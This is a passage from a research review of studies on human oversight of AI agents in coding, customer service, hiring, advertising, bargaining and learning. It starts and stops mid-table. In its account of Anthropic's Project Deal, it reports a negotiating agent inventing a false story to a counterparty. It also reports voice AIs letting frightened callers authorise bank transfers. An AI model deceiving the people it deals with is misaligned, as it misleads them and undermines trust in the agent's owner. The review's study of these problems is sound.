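| GPT-4.1 | 18.7% | 35.6% | +16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 20.5% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 20.8% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.1% | 23.9% | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.2 |

The strongest model gained the most from the user's help, and the weakest gained nothing. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well alone as GPT-4.1 but gained only 2.5 points with help, so using help seems to be partly a separate skill from working alone. GPT-4.1's lead may be exaggerated, because GPT-4.1 also played the user and judged the results.

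Two cases show how models can fail to benefit from a user's help. On coding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B got plenty of input, with the user taking 41% of the steps, but it produced a result in only 36% of tasks. On research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal 87% of the time but hardly consulted the user, and none of its proposals passed. More contact with the user might have helped Claude Sonnet 4, but it would probably have done little for Llama-3.1-8B.

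All five models failed more than 80% of the tasks alone, so the table doesn't show how a person affects strong agents. An agent that already solves 98% of tasks can gain at most two percentage points from help. The strong models in the maze were close to this limit, so the person could save them a couple of moves but could hardly raise their success rate. The benefit of a person probably rises at first, as models become able to use help, and then falls as they need less of it. No study here follows one set of tasks through both stages.

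Two studies that used the same setup do not establish that newer models gain less from human help. In Collaborative Gym, work done with a user's help won 74% of comparisons on table analysis, as judged by real users. Kotalwar et al. used a newer model and found no gain from adding colleagues, but the colleagues were copies of the agent, and answers were scored against a reference. The difference in partners alone could explain the different results. Comparing the gains at Upwork with those on GAIA has the same problem, since the tasks, the helpers and the scoring all differ.

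The kind of help a person provides probably matters more than the model's general ability. If the person mainly catches reasoning errors, their contribution should shrink as the agent makes fewer of them. If they provide a preference, a private fact or permission, a better model still needs it. A stronger agent may be better at detecting that a customer hasn't named a cabin, but it can't determine which one she wants unless she tells it or it has access to her earlier bookings. It also still needs her permission to change her ticket.

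## Trials and company data from software development

Researchers know more about AI agents in programming than in any other kind of work, partly because programming tools log what programmers do. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which preserves every earlier version. They save each small change as a commit and bundle commits into a pull request, which colleagues review before someone merges it into the main version. The tools record who took each step and when, so researchers can count a programmer's output for years before and after she starts using an agent.

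Programming also suits autonomous runs unusually well. Test suites check the work, and a team can undo most bad changes by reverting to the previous version. Few office jobs have both advantages, so an arrangement that works for programmers might fail for a purchasing manager. Even in software, reverting a faulty release doesn't recover customer data it has already leaked.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

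*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

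Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is now dated, because it comes from tools of the first half of 2025 and developers who knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may matter for longer, because companies still rely on what their engineers report. For example, O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a late-2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost. If they misjudged their speed as badly as METR's developers did, they would have reported a boost of about 49% even if AI had made no difference. They may well have become faster, but their self-reports aren't enough to establish that.

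METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

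The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

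This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves her 20% of her time overall, but if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. Randomisation makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks that people submit.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. A study could instead assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks they might have to do without AI, but even more of them might refuse to join.

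### An assistant compared with an agent

METR's trials compared AI with no AI, so they can't show how much autonomy an AI should have. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of autonomy in an experiment with 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, while the participant ran the code and decided what to do next. The agent, OpenHands, edited files, ran programs and fixed errors by itself before reporting back. Each participant had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on tasks of the same type.

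Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of the participant's time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot, but including the agent's working time brought its total to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved attention but not elapsed time. This helps only a person who has something else to do, and one participant described "just kind of sitting there".

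Some of the saved effort came from the agent installing the right software versions without being asked. With Copilot, participants had to do this themselves before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes.

However, 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. With so few people, this could be chance. One participant asked the agent why it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another complained of receiving ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. A third participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. An agent that fixes its own errors out of sight removes that help, which may affect what programmers learn and how well they can review its work.

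Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve, so the 60% suggests that people contributed something. But the study had no agent-only group, and an agent that fails a task once may succeed on another attempt. The two tools also differed in more than autonomy, since only the agent could run programs and browse the web. A cleaner test would give everyone the same agent and turn step approval on for half the tasks.

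Larger studies of real projects give some idea of what autonomy adds, though they did not assign tools at random. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that had started using agents with similar projects that had not. In the 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In the 117 that had already used AI inside their code editors, commits rose by only 3% and lines added fell by 6%.

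Agents seem to add little speed once a team has an AI assistant, but the second group is small, and its result for commits is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The projects in that group were also larger and more popular, which may make it harder to merge changes quickly.

Code complexity, measured by a standard score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. The agents may not have caused all of the increase, because complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before it started using agents.

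In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised weekly commits by 40%. Adding agents that the developer supervises brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until they deliver a pull request brought it to 180%.

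Going from supervised to autonomous agents raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number, a further gain of only about 17%. Most of the total increase came from supervised agents. This split is uncertain because developers who adopted autonomous agents also used supervised ones about five times as much as before. They may also have adopted the agents just before a busy period, when their commits would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the rise.

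### From code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues found that software releases, the packaged versions that users install, increased much less than the amount of code written. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and contributed to 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort at that stage, such as review. If the incoming output grows to *A* times its old amount and the effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

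[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* measures how much the stage depends on incoming output, and *ρ* measures how easily more incoming output can make up for a lack of effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (*ρ* = −3), which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, so that 1% more code alone would raise output by about 0.5%. Twice as much code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount by only 26%. For twice as much code to double output, the team would also have to double its reviewing.

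They chose 0.25 to fit how the gains shrink from stage to stage, so the shrinking can't be evidence that the model is right. The gains could also shrink because agents write more lines than a task needs, or because each release contains more changes than before. The estimate for releases comes from a much smaller group, because it leaves out everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool.

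Data from four app marketplaces come closer to measuring value. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

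### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

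A before-and-after figure like this includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. On that estimate, a developer would have opened about 30 pull requests in April 2026 without AI, so AI accounts for roughly 14 of the 23 extra ones.

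Even the lower figure is weaker evidence than a good trial would give, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Output rose with accumulated use, but people with more to do may use AI more. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%. The 1.46 figure could also be too low, because the method removes any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as faster automated review.

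The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both more than doubled, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, which found a slowdown in mature projects.

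None of these counts measures the value of the added code. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If AI produced 14 extra pull requests for that amount, each cost about $61 before review. The value of a pull request could range from nothing, for a feature nobody uses, to far more than $61, for a bug fix that keeps a large customer.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra pull requests. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

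| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue would predict this pattern, but it could also be a sensible response to changes that another AI had already checked.

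The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught many serious faults. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so some faults may be undiscovered. The measures also wouldn't detect code that works but is hard to follow, which slows later changes.

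*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few prolific accounts may therefore be responsible for most of the unreviewed changes.

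*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true among people working without AI. If this is typical, AI-assisted work gets the weakest review when its author is least likely to notice that the AI has misunderstood the project.

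### Better tools for reviewers, or fewer reviewers

In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of coding agents are working on the wrong problem. Researchers rate agents by how many hard tasks they finish alone. As agents improve, users' main difficulty becomes explaining what they want and checking whether they got it, and these tests don't measure either.

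They propose measuring four other qualities:

- task alignment: how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches what the user meant
- steerability: whether the agent changes course as intended when the user intervenes
- verifiability: how often the user's judgement of the result agrees with whether it is actually correct
- adaptability: how much the agent improves from one session to the next

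Verifiability is closely related to how often the reviewer repairs or spoils answers. Verifiability can fall even as the agent improves, if the agent's work becomes harder to read. Wang and colleagues point out that agents' solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Tests help less than they seem to when the same AI writes both the code and the tests. If the AI misunderstands the request, its code can pass a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

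Wang and colleagues argue that research on collaboration will stay relevant even if AI soon writes nearly all code, because someone must still decide what to build and judge the result, often using preferences or facts that the agent lacks. This is a good reason to involve people in setting goals and accepting finished work, but a weaker one for having them read every change in between.

Others object that studies with people cost too much, or that model developers should improve capabilities first and leave the user's experience to product teams. Wang and colleagues suggest simulated users as a cheaper substitute, though they concede that current ones are too cooperative and too similar to one another. They also doubt that training agents only to work alone will make them good collaborators. In *HAS-Bench*, the gains from a user's help were uneven, which gives that doubt some support.

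The company in He and colleagues' study dealt with the bottleneck mostly by having software review changes rather than by making review easier for people. Whether this was a mistake depends on how many serious faults people would have found in the changes they no longer read. The company could estimate this by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of those changes.

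## Field experiments in customer service and other dealings with people

An agent that talks to customers works without the tests and easy reversals that protect software teams. Customers receive each message as soon as the agent sends it, and no test suite shows when they are losing patience. But these conversations are easy to study in one respect, because a large company holds thousands of similar ones a day and can randomly assign who conducts them.

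### The trial at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. About 38,000 gig workers answer Taobao's customers by text chat, usually several customers at a time. In August 2024, Alibaba picked 647 of them at random for a 17-day trial, gave 302 an AI agent to supervise and left the other 345 to work as before. The data cover 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it, which served as a baseline.

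A simple rule-based chatbot sorted requests first. If it couldn't solve a customer's problem, the system classed the chat as eligible for the agent only if the problem was standard. Fewer than 10% of Taobao's chats were eligible at the time, and 5.8% were in the trial data. In an eligible chat, the agent worked out the problem from the order records and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the decision trees that workers also follow. A designated worker could watch each eligible chat and step in, while also handling ineligible chats.

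The paper's title calls this human-in-the-loop, but it was closer to supervision with escalation. The agent could finish a chat without anyone's approval, and it did so in 35% of the chats that Wang and colleagues analysed closely. The rest passed to the worker by one of three routes:

- technical: monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities, for example because the customer had changed the subject
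- emotional: monitoring software detected frustration or doubt in the customer's wording
- started by the worker: she took over before the software raised an alarm

After a handover, the worker finished the chat herself.

The next table compares workers who had the agent with those who didn't. A typical chat lasted just under eight minutes, the average rating was 3.57 out of 5, and 43% of customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem within a week.

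| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the agent | −15% | +2.3 points (could be chance) | −0.41 |
| Not eligible | −2% | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.09 |
| All | −3% | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |

Eligible chats became faster, but customers liked them less. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, they also found that repeat contacts in eligible chats rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Their conclusion that the agent hardly affected whether customers got their problem solved is therefore slightly generous.

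The ineligible chats improved even though the agent did not handle them. Workers with access to the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Wang and colleagues think that the agent freed some of the workers' attention. The gain per chat is small, but it applies to 94% of chats, so the total gain outweighs the loss on the other 6%, where the loss per chat is larger. A company that measured only the chats its agent handled would have missed the gain on the rest.

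Pay could be part of the explanation. For ineligible chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for quality. Wang and colleagues write that pay for eligible chats depended only on how many the worker handled. If so, a worker with both kinds open had a reason to give the ineligible ones her best effort.

### Why workers couldn't rescue angry customers

Alibaba randomised workers rather than handovers, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each route by pairing 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

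| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Emotional handover | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Handover started by the worker | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.86 |

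The paper misstates some changes in duration because it reports coefficients from a regression on logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. The 64.6% fall it reports for chats without a handover should be 48%, and the 40.8% rise after an emotional handover should be 50%.

When the AI agent ran into something it couldn't do, a worker could take over and leave the customer as satisfied as if a human had handled the whole chat, though the chat took longer. When the customer was already angry, the chat took 50% longer, the rating fell by almost a point, and the customer was more likely to come back with the same problem.

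Wang and colleagues give two linked reasons. First, the handover came late. Based on their averages, an angry customer had been through roughly seven exchanges with the agent before the worker appeared, compared with about three before a technical handover. Second, workers then did less. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and according to a language model's ratings of the transcripts, they were less likely to ask questions, offer concrete solutions or take the initiative. They expressed as much empathy as usual. Wang and colleagues connect this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

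Workers did make less effort, but they sent only about one-ninth fewer messages, and a worker who joins late may have less left to ask. Their replies were only a second slower than after a technical handover, and that difference could be chance. Late handover therefore probably explains more than the drop in effort does.

The matching also exaggerates the damage. An emotional handover happens only if the customer gets angry, while the matched control chats include many customers who started in the same mood and stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have become angry with a human worker too. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly varying how much frustration triggers the alarm, then comparing all the chats under each setting. The trial would also show how many unnecessary handovers an earlier alarm causes.

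An earlier alarm wouldn't recover most of the lost ratings. When each row of the table is weighted by its share of chats, the chats with no handover account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, and the emotional handovers for less than a fifth. In the chats without a handover, neither the software nor the worker had detected enough trouble to act. Customers were no more likely to come back, so their problems were apparently solved as often as before, but they liked the service less. Wang and colleagues suspect the agent's style of communication was the cause. A supervisor reading the log would have had trouble spotting this, because a mildly dissatisfied customer may not say so until the rating form appears. These are also the only chats in which the agent saved time, so putting a person into them would remove the reason for having the agent.

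### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Wang and colleagues compare two ways of assigning workers to supervise the agent. In the first, some workers only supervise and others only handle ordinary chats. The supervisors might notice trouble earlier and be more willing to step in, but they would gradually lose touch with customers' problems and spend their days with people the agent had annoyed. In the second, which Taobao used in the trial, every worker does both jobs. This design keeps workers' skills in use, and it produced the gain on ineligible chats, but a worker with several conversations open may step in late.

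The trial tested only the mixed design, so the case for specialists is an inference. That case also assumes that people whose only job is to watch will do it well, which Mackworth's vigilance studies give some reason to doubt. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers who specialise in frustrated customers would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

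Alibaba built this agent in May 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. A current agent would probably need fewer technical handovers and could handle far more than 6% of chats. It is less clear that customers would like it better, since ratings fell even in chats where the agent needed no help. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so there is no longer a control group for measuring how the effects have changed.

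People often mention Klarna, which offers deferred payment for online purchases, as a second example. According to the Tuck School of Business, Klarna replaced most of its customer service staff with AI in 2024 to cut costs, found that the AI struggled with complex problems and subtle interactions, and brought people back. This was a business decision, not an experiment with a control group, and a company can change course because of cost, publicity or a new strategy as well as poor service. The reversal suggests that Klarna's managers thought they had relied too much on AI, but it doesn't show by how much or which conversations went wrong.

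### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

The best evidence that agents can handle a sensitive conversation comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, 67,056 were eligible for the experiment, and 53,660 went directly to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The remaining applicants could choose between the two.

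The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, covering eligibility, experience, education and career goals, and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and test and decided whether to make an offer. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, the company automated information gathering and left the decision to people.

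The AI did better than the human interviewers, although the company's recruiters had predicted that it would do worse. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those a person interviewed, a rise of 12%. The share of all applicants who started the job rose by 18%, and the share still employed after a month rose by 17%.

The higher offer rate does not appear to come from recruiters lowering their standards. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be there a month later, whereas lower standards would normally make both less likely. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

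They attribute this to consistency. Dozens of recruiters repeating the same interview will differ in what they ask and what they forget, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI interviews covered more topics on average, but the share that counted as comprehensive was only slightly higher (42% versus 39%).

The review process is another possible explanation. Recruiters reviewed interviews conducted by the AI or by themselves, but not by other recruiters. They may be stricter with an applicant, or more tired of him, after talking to him themselves. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores, mostly by rating more applicants medium rather than low, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. The experiment can't separate the effect of better questions from that of a reviewer who hadn't conducted the interview.

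Most applicants didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a person. In surveys, applicants found the AI less natural than a human interviewer but rated the interview about as highly. After AI interviews, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after human interviews. But 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

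The company may have saved less time than it seems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one they had held themselves. Delegating the interviews shifted some of the work to checking, as in software development. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, but the company had no role in the analysis.

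These results are consistent with those from Taobao because the two kinds of conversation differ. An applicant wants something from the company and so has a reason to be patient, while a customer with a missing refund already has a grievance. The interview also follows a fixed list of topics. A poor interview does the company little lasting harm if the recruiter notices it before deciding, but a Taobao customer has already read the bad replies by the time a worker takes over.

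### Teams that make advertisements

People also need tact and rapport to work with a colleague, but not to work with an agent that replaces one. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested how this difference affects people's work. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave each pair 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Only a person could submit an advertisement, so each one passed a human check. Ju and Aral did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

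People with an agent sent 56% more messages but made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. They gave more instructions and spent less effort on encouragement and small talk. Each person produced 50% more advertisements than a person in a human pair, but a pair still produced about a third more in total than one person with an agent. The pairs also had an extra step, because both members had to confirm each submission.

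Independent raters scored the text from people with agents 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images from human pairs 0.14 points higher. The text from people with agents was also more alike, which matters to an advertiser who wants to try different ideas. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two groups' advertisements did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and reading time.

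Friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs but lower output in teams with an agent, where direct instructions were associated with better results. Ju and Aral present these as signs of how people should work with agents, but they measured the styles and did not assign them, so people who were good at the task may simply have given clearer instructions. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it shows that an agent could partly replace a second person, but not that the first person gained from having a partner.

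### Agents that negotiate for people

*HAS-Bench* showed that results from simulated bargaining depend heavily on the personality developers give the simulated user, so tests with real people and real goods are more useful for bargaining than for other tasks. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one such test. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent under ten minutes telling its AI model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted it to bargain. Agents then advertised the items and haggled with one another for a week, without a human approving any deal. The employees afterward exchanged the goods in person.

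The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents made the kind of mistakes that are likely after a short briefing. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and another invented a story about moving house while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog.

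Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

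Participants didn't notice the gap. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4, the midpoint, meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result from Opus and 11 preferred the one from Haiku, which is close to an even split.

This shows that people who approve a deal at the end of a negotiation may not be able to tell whether they could have got a better one. If each participant had approved deals before they became final, the man with the snowboard could have refused a second one. But someone offered $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't know that a better agent would have got $65, as happened in one case, and so has no reason to refuse. The seller needs outside information to judge the price, such as recent sales of similar items or a second agent's attempt. A limit set in advance,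 such as the 3% ceiling on the supplier contract, prevents the worst deals but doesn't show whether a better one was available.

Anthropic's participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were trading small items and would see each other at work the next day. The company says the market wasn't especially adversarial and that it doesn't recommend running agents this way in practice. The test also had no comparison market in which people bargained for themselves. It therefore shows that agents can complete deals and that the choice of model affects the price, but it doesn't show whether the agents got better or worse terms than the participants would have got themselves.

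### Where consistent talk is enough

Together, the experiments support letting an agent handle a conversation on its own when the topics are known in advance and a person reviews the result before it binds anyone. Such conversations mostly require the agent to be polite, patient and consistent. The interviews were of this kind, as are many routine purchasing exchanges, such as asking a supplier for a delivery schedule or following up on a missing form.

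AI has done worse at repairing a bad experience. Besides the angry customers at Taobao, Wang and colleagues cite a trial by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) in which AI help made online chats faster and customers happier in some cases but did poorly when the company had already failed the customer once. A company often knows about such failures before the chat begins, from an open complaint or a second contact about the same order. It could send these customers straight to a person instead of waiting for software to detect anger.

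The person also needs the authority to do something the agent can't. At Taobao, workers and the agent followed the same standard procedures, so a customer who had rejected the agent's answer might wait for a human and get the same one. This may partly explain why the rescue failed, but nobody has tested it. Giving workers some discretion over refunds would be a simple way to test this.

Authority also matters when one party has to pressure the other. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by telephone. Debtors may find it easier to break a promise to a machine, but the citation doesn't establish the cause.

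*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls where the words and the tone of voice both mattered. All four acted on the words rather than the tone. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, they hung up on people who were crying but said they were fine, let frightened callers authorise bank transfers, and took sarcastic agreement as consent. A supervisor who reads only a transcript would miss the same signs, so an escalation system for phone calls needs to monitor the sound as well as the text.

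Many workers also want to keep the interpersonal parts of their jobs, and in purchasing there is a practical reason to let them. If the packaging supplier is still annoyed about a late payment, the manager should call to apologize before the agent sends its first message about price. The Taobao results suggest that an apology after several rounds of automated haggling would come too late.

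## Experiments on what people learn when AI does the work

Researchers study whether people learn less when AI helps them by having some practise a task with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without AI.

A person's learning is their unaided score after practice minus their unaided score before it. The effect of AI on learning is the average gain among people who practised with AI minus the average gain among those who practised without it. This measure doesn't include the quality of the work they produced during practice. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, connects this to an older finding in psychology that recalling facts and correcting one's own mistakes make practice feel harder, but often make the learning last longer. An assistant that removes this effort can therefore improve people's work while reducing how much they learn.

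In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available to some of them, then alone again. From the first phase to the last, the average reward rate, which measured success on the puzzles, rose by 1.95 for people without AI, by 1.66 when AI help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. Cheap help reduced learning by about a third, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. People also did better while using AI than they did alone afterward.

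### School mathematics with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what students learn when they practise with AI in ordinary lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and some with neither. All of them then took an exam without AI.

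Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have wrongly ranked the plain chatbot above no AI.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", getting answers they would otherwise have had to work out. The tutor largely removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Fan adds that failing to detect a loss in the tutor group doesn't prove there was none.

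Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed in much the same way. If students can't tell that they are learning less, they have no reason to change how they use the chatbot.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each programmer had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could,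 and afterwards gave them a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them.

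The gap was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails) and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the debugging gap to the extra practice people got without AI. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the extra errors often involved the concepts the quiz tested. Similarly, a student in Chen and colleagues' coding experiment said that Copilot's mistakes helped them understand the changes.

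Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
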